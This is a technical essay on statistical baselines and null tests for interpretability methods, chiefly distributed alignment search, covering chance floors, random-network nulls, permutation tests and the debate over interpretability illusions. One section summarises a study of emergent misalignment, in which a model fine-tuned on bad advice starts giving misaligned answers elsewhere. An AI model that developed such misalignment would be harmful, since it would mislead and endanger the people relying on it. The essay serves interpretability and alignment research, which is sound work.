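On a yes/no task, some alignments that separate no variables still have an IIA well above 50%, the score for guessing, so 50% can be the wrong baseline even though it is the usual one. An experimenter can calculate these alignments' scores from the sampling scheme alone, before training any map.

### What an alignment that separates nothing scores

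Suppose we test *both equality relations* on a network that always solves the task. Each equality holds half the time, and the interventions swap Y1 alone, Y2 alone and both variables in equal proportions, as in the experiments of Sutter and colleagues. If the map puts everything the later layers use into the coordinates assigned to Y1, the coordinates assigned to Y2 have no effect on the output. This alignment is trivial because each intervention replaces both equalities or neither.

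Write b1 and b2 for the values of the two equalities on the base, and s1 and s2 for their values on the source.

- Swapping Y1 alone replaces everything that matters, so the network gives its ordinary answer to the source, [s1 = s2]. The counterfactual label is [s1 = b2]. These agree only when s2 = b2, which is half the time.
- Swapping Y2 alone does nothing, so the network gives its ordinary answer to the base, [b1 = b2]. The label is [b1 = s2], and again they agree half the time.
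- Swapping both variables, with the same source for both, makes the network give its answer to the source. The label is also [s1 = s2], so they always agree.

The total is

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 50\% + \tfrac13 \cdot 50\% + \tfrac13 \cdot 100\% = 66.7\%.$$

Under this scheme 50% is the wrong floor, and an experimenter who gets 67% has found nothing.

The 100% requires both variables to take their values from the same source. If Y1 comes from one source and Y2 from another, the label combines two different runs, while the network still gives its answer to Y1's source. The label and the answer agree half the time, so the floor drops to 50%. Sutter and colleagues' formula for their interventions uses a separate source for each variable, so 50% is probably the right floor for their results, and probably for the original DAS results too. Geiger and colleagues got 0.50 in layer 3, where only a linear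 readout follows. Some rotation there puts the readout direction into Y1's coordinates, and that rotation would have scored about 0.67 with a shared source.

With a shared source, the floor also depends on the network's accuracy *a* on the task. The trivial alignment scores (1 + *a*)/3, which is 66.7% for a perfect network and 50% for a random one. A perfectly trained network therefore scores about 17 points higher than a random one even if the map separates nothing, and a comparison with an untrained network would count this difference as evidence.

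Balance also matters, even with separate sources. If each equality holds with probability *p*, the trivial alignment scores *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 50% when *p* is 0.5 and 82% when *p* is 0.1. If the experimenter draws the objects as independent random vectors, almost no pair is equal, and the trivial alignment scores nearly 100%.

### Designs that reward copying the whole state

In indirect object identification, the choice of names can create the same problem. Suppose the base is the mango sentence, in which Kristi gives the mango away, and the source is the same sentence with Juana as the giver. The counterfactual label is "Kristi", which is also the ordinary answer to the source, so copying the entire hidden state succeeds on every such pair. Using different names in the source removes this shortcut, because a copied state would then produce a name that is not in the base.

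The sentence pairs in *CausalGym* are designed so that the target is always the source's next word. Swapping the whole state would therefore succeed trivially, and the benchmark is informative only because its interventions change a single direction.

In the distributive law task, the sampling ensures that an alignment that swaps nothing scores 50%, but one that swaps everything can score higher. The And-Or algorithm returns True when its two variables, U and V, are both true. Suppose each is true half the time before the selection, and the experimenter swaps U alone. The label is then "the source's U and the base's V", while copying the whole state gives "the source's U and the source's V". If the source's U is false, both are False. If it is true, they agree only when the two runs have the same V, which happens half the time. Copying everything therefore scores 75%. The algorithms that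 Sutter and colleagues had not built into their networks scored 65% to 75% with simple maps, and part of that may come from alignments like this one.

One remedy, which requires no new data, is to report a separate score for the pairs whose counterfactual label differs from both the base's answer and the source's answer. A trivial alignment always produces one of those two answers, so it scores 0% on these pairs, while an alignment that separates the variables scores 100%. For a swap of Y1 in the equality task, a quarter of all pairs qualify, those in which each equality has a different value in the base than in the source.

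### Random subspaces of the same size

Researchers who find a subspace often compare it with a random one of the same dimension. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) makes this comparison in a study of emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on bad advice about one topic starts behaving badly on unrelated ones. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf looked for directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separate "the speaker is reckless" from "the speaker is careful". Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after each description of the speaker, and used the differences between its hidden states to find a four-dimensional subspace at each of three layers.

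Nadaf then removed this subspace from the hidden states on every forward pass during fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random four-dimensional subspace at the same layers left it at 27.5%.

Nadaf states two limits of this control:

- The random subspace matches the real one in dimension, layers and operation, but not in how much of the hidden state it carries. The hidden state has 5,120 dimensions, so a random four-dimensional subspace holds on average 4/5,120 of its squared length, or 0.08%. The persona subspace could hold much more. Removing almost nothing should have almost no effect, whether or not the persona subspace is special.
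- There was only one random draw. The confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between random subspaces.

Random controls can have an effect too. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented the fine-tuning from changing the weights along certain directions. This lowered a log-probability measure of misalignment by 0.541. The same constraint on random directions lowered it by 0.149, with an interval that excludes zero. Over a quarter of the effect might therefore come from constraining the weights, regardless of direction.

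For DAS, the equivalent control is to draw a random orthogonal matrix, assign its first *k* coordinates to the variable, and measure IIA without training. Averaged over draws, the swap moves the base's hidden state a fraction *k*/*d* of the way towards the source's:

$$\mathbb{E}[h'] = h + \frac{k}{d}\,(h_s - h).$$

With an intervention size of 1 out of 1,024 dimensions, a typical random swap changes almost nothing, so the control scores about the same as no intervention. At half the hidden dimension, the size that Sutter and colleagues used for their language models, a random swap moves the hidden state halfway to the source's on average. The control is therefore most useful at large sizes. At small sizes, the experimenter could draw the random directions from the span of the differences between hidden states, which would make the edits closer in size to the learned ones.

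Testing a random subspace takes only an evaluation, so an experimenter can easily try a thousand. But these subspaces aren't optimized. If a learned rotation beats all thousand, gradient descent has improved on a random starting point, which it can also do on a wide random network. Random subspaces can therefore supplement the untrained-network baseline but can't replace it.

### From one comparison to a distribution

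Measuring the score a procedure gives when there is no effect is usually safer than calculating it. Nadaf compared three separately fine-tuned models and found that their hidden states had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity index of 0.90. Unrelated shifts should score about 0.014 by calculation, but when Nadaf ran random weight updates of matching form through the same analysis, they scored 0.11, because one of its steps leaves some correlation behind. The real result is far above both figures, but a result of 0.10 would have been about seven times the calculated baseline and still no evidence of a shared shift.

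*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for multiple comparisons.

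The test has four steps:

1. Choose a score T that measures how well the explanation fits. For DAS this would be IIA on held-out interventions.
2. Run the whole method on the trained network to get the observed score.
3. Make B null networks, for example by redrawing the weights at random, and run the whole method again on each one.
4. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the observed one, and compute

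$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The ones count the trained network as one of the B + 1 networks. If it were no different from the null networks, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so with 20 null networks it would come first with probability 1/21. This reasoning works for any B, so the test's false positive rate never exceeds the chosen threshold. Without the ones, a single null network that scored lower than the trained network would be enough to give p = 0.

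### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. An experimenter searches for an alignment between one trained network and an algorithm, once with a RevNet and once with a rotation, and repeats each search on 20 random networks.

| Map | Trained network | Random networks | Null scores at or above the trained one | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevNet | 96% | 88% to 99% | 3 | 4/21 = 0.19 |
| Rotation | 85% | 49% to 62% | 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |

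The RevNet has the higher IIA, at 96%, but three random networks scored at least as high, so its score is unremarkable. The rotation's IIA of 85% is higher than every null score, and its p-value just passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

If the experimenter had stopped after five random networks, the rotation's p-value could not have been lower than 1/6, or about 0.17, however far its score exceeded theirs. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 null runs, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

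The p-value depends only on how the scores rank. If the best random network had scored 84% instead of 62%, the rotation's p-value would still be 0.048, but the result would be much less impressive. The gap between the rotation's score and the best random network's score is therefore worth reporting alongside the p-value.

The ranking can also understate the evidence. Suppose five random networks score between 49% and 52% and the trained one scores 98%. The p-value is 0.17, yet few people would attribute that gap to luck. A test that uses the size of the gap requires an assumption about the shape of the null distribution, for example that it is roughly normal. This is risky because an alignment map's IIA can jump late in training, so scores on random networks may fall into two groups, one from searches that succeeded and one from searches that failed. Five failed searches near 50% would then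 be weak evidence of how high a sixth could score.

Using several trained networks can also give a small p-value from a few runs. With five trained and five random networks, there are 252 ways to choose which five scores belong to the trained ones. If all five trained networks score higher than all five random ones, a permutation test gives p = 1/252, or 0.004, after only ten searches. This tests the broader claim that networks trained this way score higher than random ones, whereas the Monte Carlo test concerns a single trained network.

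### Better than guessing but not better than a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to linear probes, with 100 random networks in each experiment, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

In the sentiment experiment, probes predicted whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative from BERT's hidden state at one layer, averaged over the words. The experiment used 1,000 sentences with ten-fold cross-validation. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the same layer in randomly initialised BERTs, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

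Random weights keep most information about the input, so a probe on an untrained network can still learn that "terrible" indicates negative sentiment. The result doesn't show that BERT has no representation of sentiment. Each probe had about 900 training sentences for 768 input dimensions, so the comparison was probably noisy, and a probe trained on more data might have separated the trained network from the untrained one.

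For part-of-speech tags, the experiment used 500 sentences and probes on individual words. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers. Only those layers remained significantly better than random networks, and their margin was much smaller than over the simple baseline. The other layers may well carry information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers, so the relevant measure is how much the trained layers add.

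In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model as it read their names. The 100 null networks had random transformer blocks but kept the trained word vectors. The word vectors alone predicted the coordinates with an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random blocks lowered the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. In the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the null.

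So the trained blocks help somewhat in predicting place coordinates, but most of the predictive power comes from the word vectors. Someone who compared the model only with guessing would have credited the whole effect to its layers. If the null had used fully random networks, the trained word vectors would have counted as part of what the model computes, so the claim the test supports depends on the choice of null.

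### What the test costs for DAS

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many null comparisons take little compute, because several of them need a single forward pass or less. This is true when the method itself is computationally light, but DAS needs a new alignment search for each null network.

Choosing among settings multiplies the number of searches. Geiger and colleagues ran 27 searches per algorithm, and repeating them on 20 null networks as well as the network being tested would take 27 × 21 = 567. Fixing the layer and the intervention size in advance leaves only the three seeds, which reduces the total to 3 × 21 = 63. If several training runs of the same model are available, the experimenter can choose the settings on one and run the test on another.

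A search over a grid also needs a single test that compares the trained network's best score with each null network's best score. Running nine separate tests, one for each combination of layer and size in that grid, would give at least one false positive up to 37% of the time at a threshold of 0.05.

The same applies to seeds. Suppose an experimenter compares the best of ten seeds on the trained network with a single seed on each of 20 random networks. If the trained network is no better and all the variation comes from the seeds, the 30 scores come from the same distribution, and the highest is one of the trained network's ten with probability 1/3. The test would then give p = 0.048 a third of the time, when it should do so about one time in 21. Each null network therefore needs ten seeds too, which makes 210 searches for one algorithm at one layer and one size. Each search by Sutter and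 colleagues took at most 50 passes over the training interventions, so 210 searches are manageable on a 16-neuron network, but they may not be on a large language model.

The experimenter can often stop early. With 20 planned null runs and a threshold of 0.05, a single null score at or above the observed one already makes p at least 2/21, or about 0.095, so the remaining runs can't bring it below the threshold. An 8-layer RevNet on indirect object identification would probably fail this test on the first random network. All 20 runs are needed only if every null score stays below the observed one.

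Resampling the test set takes much less compute than the null runs, but it doesn't replace them. With 10,000 test interventions, an IIA of 90% has a standard error of only 0.3 points. That error reflects only the precision of the measurement for one particular map, and a second search might find a quite different map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that IIA is usually reported as a single number, although it depends on a finite sample of pairs and often on a random search.

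The difference seems to matter in circuit discovery, a related method that looks for the small set of a network's connections responsible for a behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) drew 100 resampled datasets and reran the entire discovery procedure on each, for tasks that included indirect object identification. The resulting circuits varied a great deal. Alignment maps may be more stable than circuits, but an experimenter can only find out by repeating the search.

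Shuffled variables can also supply the null scores, one for each shuffle. The p-value then concerns the variable, not the effect of training.

### Why a rotated network is not a null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists nulls that take little compute, including random rotations of the hidden state at the layer under study. Random rotation fails as a null for DAS with orthogonal maps if the experimenter undoes the rotation before the next layer.

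Let Q be the random rotation. The rotated network has the hidden state Qh where the original had h, and it applies Qᵀ before the next layer, so its outputs are unchanged. Suppose R is the best alignment map for the original network. On the rotated network, the map RQᵀ gives exactly the same coordinates, because

$$(RQ^\top)(Qh) = Rh.$$

After the swap, the inverse map returns the edited state in rotated form, and Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so the later layers receive exactly the same edited state as in the original experiment. Since RQᵀ is orthogonal, the search can find it, and the best possible IIA is the same for the rotated and original networks. Apart from differences in training, every null score would be about as high as the real one, and the test would reject a good alignment.

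A rotation works as a null for identity maps, which can swap only whole neurons. If IIA with an identity map drops after the rotation, the variable was stored in particular neurons, not just in some subspace. A rotation is probably not a useful null for RevNets, because a flexible map can largely absorb it.

If the experimenter leaves the rotation in place, the later layers receive states unlike any in training, and the network will probably stop doing the task. That is a different null, close to randomising the blocks after the swap. A low IIA there would show that the score depends on trained layers receiving the kind of states they were trained on, which there is little reason to doubt for a network that solves the task.

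## Wrong conclusions that pass these baselines

An alignment can pass every control described so far and still give a false account of the network. Suppose a rotation scores 90% on a trained network, scores about 50% on random networks and on a shuffled variable, and works on new names. The experimenter can conclude that training gave the network something the rotation relies on. But the network may have learned a different algorithm from the hypothesised one, or the swap may work through a pathway that has no effect without the intervention.

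### Networks with a built-in algorithm

The most direct way to learn how often a test gives the wrong answer is to run it on networks whose algorithm is already known. Sutter and colleagues did this on the distributive law task with the two networks they trained, with a method Geiger and colleagues published in 2022, to implement And-Or-And and And-Or.

A quarter of the training examples are ordinary inputs with the right answer. In the rest, the experimenter swaps the activations of the neurons assigned to the first variable, the second variable or both, and trains the weights until the output matches the counterfactual label. The network can match these labels only if the chosen neurons carry the variables and the later layers read them from there. Both networks solved the task more than 99.9% of the time. Linear maps gave the true algorithm a score of about 1.0 and the false one 0.65 to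 0.75, while RevNet scores did not distinguish the two.

A single pair of inputs shows why the false algorithm, And-Or, should fail. Here a, b and c are the three equalities in order. And-Or-And stores "a and b" and "b and c", while And-Or stores b and "a or c". In the base, only the first pair of objects matches, and in the source, only the middle pair does. Under And-Or, taking b from the source makes both variables True, so the counterfactual label is True. But in a network that stores only And-Or-And's variables, both variables are False in both runs, so no swap between the two hidden states should change the answer. A RevNet that gets such pairs right is presumably using traces of the separate equalities, which remain in layer 2 although the later layers don't use them.

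Unlike the other baselines, these networks give the score of a wrong hypothesis about a trained network that solves the task. But they are an easy case for linear maps because the experimenters put each variable in its own neurons, so they show little about how a linear map would do on a network that stores its variables non-linearly. One could test this by fixing the map at a random RevNet during training, instead of the identity, so that the network has to learn a non-linear code. As far as I know, nobody has tried this.

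When the network is trained normally, which algorithm scores best can depend on the choice of map. And-Or scored higher with linear maps, but even a one-layer RevNet of width 4 scored almost perfectly on And-Or-And, while And-Or never reached a perfect score in layer 2 at any width. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that And-Or may not be a true abstraction of the network. A researcher who had tested only And-Or with rotations would have had no reason to doubt And-Or. The remedy is to list the plausible alternatives in advance and score them all with the same maps at the same layers.

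Two algorithms that both score well don't always conflict. For example, *left equality relation* is a coarser description of a network that implements *both equality relations*, so both descriptions can be true.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers usually test two or three algorithms, so they don't learn how many others would also have fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) answered this question for networks small enough to search exhaustively.

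Their first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, trained to compute XOR (True if exactly one input is True). They listed all 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement with AND, OR and negation. For each formula, they tried every assignment of its intermediate values to groups of neurons and measured IIA. They trained no alignment map. A mapping only specifies which activations of a neuron group count as 0 and which as 1.

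A search with just two candidate formulas found 159 different mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each formula. A second search worked in the opposite order, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting their neurons. It found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

The ambiguity grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

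Counting these explanations separately exaggerates how much some of them differ. In one network that Méloux and colleagues describe, four of the 56 formulas fit. The first computes "not both" and "at least one" and combines them with AND. The second computes the negations of these two values in the same neurons, so it is the same computation with the labels reversed. The other two are also a relabelled pair, and they only add a redundant step to the first formula. I would count these four as one idea with a superfluous variant. Two neurons both carry "at least one", and some of the other mappings differ only in which of the two they use.

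The task also makes coincidental matches likely. Two bits give four inputs and so 16 base-source pairs for each variable, which leaves two formulas few chances to disagree. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. An algorithm for a language task makes far more predictions, so fewer alternatives should fit, but an exhaustive search to check this isn't feasible.

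Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. These networks are not nulls in the usual sense, since they do compute the gate. The finding suggests that the ambiguity comes from the criterion itself, because more than one explanation can reach perfect IIA even when the alignment map cannot learn the task.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works. But the claim that a network implements a particular algorithm is harder to defend when an incompatible one scores just as well. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve this problem, since it would mean dismissing a very different algorithm for having one more node.

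### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

Rival algorithms are a problem even if every swap does what it appears to do. But a swap can also give the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* This can happen even with a single direction, the least flexible distributed swap. The mechanism resembles the one in the thought experiment about gender and verb agreement.

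Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output ignores h1, so h1 is causally disconnected. The value h2 is dormant, meaning it would affect the output but is zero for every input. Only h3 carries the signal to the output. Suppose the base is x = 1, the source is x = 5, and we swap the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the diagonal between the first two coordinates.

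1. The base's hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the source's is (5, 0, 5).
2. Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2. The whole difference comes from h1.
3. The swap adds this difference along v, so it adds (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden state.
4. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The output equals the source's output, as if the swap had replaced x. But the direction v has no h3 component, so h3 keeps its old value of 1. The swap read the difference between the inputs from h1 and wrote it into h2, creating a state that no input produces.

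Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used layer 8, which lies between the attention heads that signal which name to avoid and the heads that copy out the answer. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, which expands the hidden state, here from 768 numbers to 3,072, and then multiplies the result by a matrix that shrinks it back to 768. That matrix maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, so many directions in the expanded state are disconnected from the output. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP contributes almost nothing to the task.

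They trained DAS to find one direction for name order inside the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running hidden state to which every layer adds its output. The two sentences in every test pair differed only in name order, so a successful swap makes the model prefer the wrong name. The "shift" in the table is the percentage of the model's log-odds preference for the right name that the swap removes. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name.

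| What the experimenter swaps | MLP: shift | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: shift | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Everything at that site | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the four rows are consistent with a direction that carries name order. Every direction in the residual stream is read by some later layer, so "connected" there means the 192 dimensions that the three main name-copying heads read. In the MLP, the direction loses most of its effect when the part that cannot affect the output is removed, and swapping the whole MLP does not shift the output the intended way.

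The MLP direction would have passed the test on new names. Makelov and colleagues evaluated it on names, objects, places and sentence templates not used in training. I expect it would also have beaten a fully random GPT-2, because a random model has no trained heads that copy names, and the maps fitted to random Pythia models failed on new names.

In a narrower control, Makelov and colleagues replaced only the MLP's weights with random matrices. They still found a direction in the MLP, and its effect was even stronger. The search evidently depends on the trained layers around the MLP but not on anything the MLP learned.

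They found a stronger version of the same pattern in factual recall, where the task is to make GPT-2 XL answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Directions inside the MLPs changed the model's answers, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. This would explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers where the model did not seem to store them.

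### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" for these cases in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is that nothing keeps the hidden states that inputs produce from varying along directions that the later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. I think this is right, so finding a disconnected part is not a reason to reject an alignment.

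They also use the same toy network to argue that the check rejects good directions. Everyone agrees that h3 is a proper direction there. Its connected part, the projection onto the output weights, is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 20% of the effect remains.

That figure comes from leaving the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping the subspace it spans, which uses a vector of length 1 and gives exactly 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the drop larger, but rescaling makes it smaller. With rescaling, h3 passes the check, but so does the misleading diagonal, because the toy network has only one output and both directions have the same connected line. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and h3 only 20%, so the check ranks them in the wrong order.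 The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer lets the diagonal take the place of h3.

Wu and colleagues' third objection is that a direction that flips 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of the examples right, shows that the search found nothing. In their own study of Alpaca, they saw IIAs of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer on its own. I find the objection convincing for a study that reports IIA, because nobody would publish 4.2% as an alignment. It is weaker against the factual recall experiment, where the swaps did change the model's answers.

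The remaining disagreement is about what a successful swap is evidence for. Makelov and colleagues show that a direction can steer the output on new sentences even though the component that contains it plays almost no part in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues show that failing the check doesn't make the swap's predicted effects wrong. The claim that swapping the MLP direction changes the answer as the algorithm predicts is partly true, but the evidence in the table is against the claim that the network computes the answer this way.

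The second claim could still be true if the MLP contains two copies of name order whose effects cancel, so that swapping one copy changes the output and swapping both does not. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that it would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the published version of their paper, so the two groups may not disagree much.

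For DAS, it helps to swap the whole component as well as the subspace, and to randomise that component alone. It also helps to search in the residual stream, where information from earlier layers can't bypass the swap. That lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because Sutter and colleagues' parasite features need only a direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output.

### Hidden states that no input produces

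A swap combines parts of two runs, and the result may be a hidden state unlike any the network has on real inputs. This is common, and the state (3, 2, 1) in the toy network is an extreme case. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* measures how often it happens and examines when it matters.

The study measures how far three methods move hidden states from natural ones: adding the difference between two classes' mean hidden states, replacing a hidden state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. The first two use Llama 3 8B, and the third repeats the Alpaca experiment. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, the distance was larger than the baseline distance between natural states and other natural states.

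Some of this is unavoidable because of geometry. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r. Take a base at the top edge of the disc and a source at the right edge, and swap the horizontal coordinate. The new state is 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Swaps are certain to stay inside the natural range only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values also occurs naturally. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes have this property. The same argument applies to DAS in the coordinates its map produces.

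An experimenter can sometimes claim to have found the coordinates that matter even if a swap moves activations outside their natural range. The change may lie in directions that the later layers ignore, so their computation stays the same. Or the later layers may depend only on a coordinate's sign, so the output is unaffected when a swap pairs a small positive value with a state that normally goes with a large one.

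In the harmful cases, the unusual state gets the expected answer by an unusual route. One example from the study needs only four hidden values and the readout

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4,$$

where the sign of y is the answer. On every real input, h1 equals h2, so the two cancel and the answer depends on h3 and h4. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base, with y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, with y = −1. Swapping only h2 gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The answer flips to the source's, and the experimenter may conclude that h2 decides the answer, although it never does on real inputs. Exact cancellation of this kind is probably rare in practice, as the study notes.

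Its other example, which doesn't need cancellation, adds the mean difference between two classes to a state from the second class. This flips the answer to the first class as intended, but the flip comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural state of both classes.

An intervention can also look harmless on the test set but cause unexpected behavior in other contexts. In an extension of this example, the edited state gives the expected answer in most contexts, but in some, a context signal too weak to matter in an ordinary run makes the network give a third answer. Only tests in those contexts would reveal this, and no experimenter can test every context.

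IIA doesn't measure how far edited states are from natural ones. In a synthetic task with ten classes, the study trained one alignment with the usual DAS loss and another with a loss that pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. Their IIAs were 0.997 and 0.999, but their distances from the natural states were 0.032 and 0.007. Across 30 alignments, those with larger distances in training tended to have lower IIA on classes left out of training (R² of 0.73). In the Alpaca experiment, adding a small amount of the new loss to the usual one reduced the distance without lowering IIA.

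Reporting this distance next to IIA takes little extra compute, because the experimenter already has the edited states. It would expose the crudest alignments to random networks, such as the one in the sixteen-pair example that sent mixed vectors to states far from any real one. It won't expose them all, because a flexible map only has to reach *some* state that gives the right answer, and if real inputs already produce each answer, that state can be close to a real one. The study also gives no general rule for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence, and it warns that a smaller distance doesn't rule out active hidden pathways.

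### When both networks score 100%

The baselines can also lead an experimenter to the opposite error, dismissing an algorithm that the network does implement. When a RevNet scores 100% on both a trained and an untrained network, the gap is zero whether or not training produced the mechanism, because no trained network can score above 100%. The zero gap is therefore not evidence that the trained network has no special claim to the algorithm.

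Sutter and colleagues successfully trained a network to implement the And-Or-And algorithm. With a RevNet, this network scores near 1.0 on And-Or-And, but ordinary random networks often score above 0.8. Even a perfect score would therefore often beat the random baseline by less than 20 points. With linear maps, the trained network scored about 1.0 on And-Or-And and 0.75 on And-Or, a gap of about 25 points between the two algorithms.

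The 410-million-parameter Pythia model is a similar case. Tests using RevNets did not distinguish the trained model from its randomly initialized version when the training and test data shared names, but they did when the names were different. The first comparison therefore did not detect a real difference.

A permutation test doesn't help when the trained network and all 20 random ones score 100%. The p-value is 1, which means only that this score can't separate them. Similarly, if the map reaches 100% on both the real and the shuffled variable, selectivity is 0, which means only that the score can't separate those two variables.

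When both networks score near the ceiling, the experimenter needs a measure that can still tell them apart. One option is the size of the smallest map that reaches a given score. For the Pythia model, that size fell during training, even while the 8-layer map's score stayed flat. Probing researchers tried similar trade-offs between accuracy and complexity, but Sutter and colleagues note that they never agreed on how to balance the two. A smaller intervention size or a harder held-out set can also lower the random network's score. If no such change separates the two networks, the right conclusion is that the experiment could not determine whether the trained network implements the algorithm.

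## What recent studies report and what has been proposed as standard

None of the four papers compared below runs all of these controls. All four use distributed alignment search (DAS) and date from 2025 or 2026, but they are too small a sample to show how common any omission is. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* and *Arithmetic in the Wild* each apply DAS to a particular behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares DAS with other ways of locating a variable in a language model. Sutter and colleagues test DAS itself. "None" in the table means the paper reports no such control with its main alignment results.

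| | *Pronoun Fidelity* | *Arithmetic in the Wild* | Mueller and colleagues | Sutter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Rotation, learned intervention size | 1 to 16 orthogonal directions | Orthogonal directions | Identity, orthogonal, RevNet |
| Untrained network | None | None | None | Initial weights and checkpoints |
| Shuffled variable | None | None | None | None |
| Unseen entities | None stated | None, random split of pairs | New names in one task's private test set | New names in one experiment |
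| Random or full-state swap | Full state, for a separate analysis | Full state, to choose token positions | Full state, on every task | None |
| Seeds for the map | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 to 10 on the small networks |

Only the paper that set out to test DAS has an untrained baseline.

### Two applied studies

The pronoun study examines how a model fills the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair" when the text has given the technician one pronoun and a customer another. It tests three algorithms: use the pronoun stated for the technician (group binding), the last pronoun mentioned (recency), or the pronoun the model associates with the occupation (stereotype). The study trained rotations at every second layer of six models and kept the layer with the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the evaluation set. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three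 algorithms scored 0.78, 0.78 and 0.74, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three pronouns. The study concludes that every mechanism is recoverable somewhere in the network.

Choosing the layer on the evaluation set inflates these scores somewhat, but the lack of a full-state comparison matters more. In each algorithm the intermediate variable determines the pronoun, so the counterfactual label is the algorithm's answer on the source. Copying the entire hidden state at the answer position, in a late enough layer, makes the model repeat its own answer to the source. In one of the three datasets, the example source mentions only the technician, and Gemma-2-9B picks the right pronoun on such texts 93.6% of the time. A full-state swap could therefore score about 94% on that dataset for both group binding and recency, without showing which one the model uses.

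To check whether the rotations differ from one another, each was frozen and tested on all three datasets. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on the dataset that isolates recency, and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two, so it doesn't simply push the output towards any label. The group-binding and stereotype rotations overlapped. But all three hypotheses came from earlier work on how models behave on this task, so the comparison doesn't include a variable that the network has no reason to compute.

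In the paper's analysis of attention heads, zeroing 11 selected heads in OLMo-2-1B cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while zeroing 11 random heads as a control cut it by 0.07.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* studies questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and concludes that Llama-3.1-8B first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. For each task, the researchers sampled 4,096 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and set aside 512 for testing.

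This split is very weak for weekdays. There are only 98 weekday prompts, and the model gets 70 of them right, which gives 4,900 possible ordered pairs. Practically every test prompt must therefore also appear in training. If the sampling allows repeats, about half of the test *pairs* do too. The test IIA of 98.5% for the number of days to add is thus poor evidence that the map generalises.

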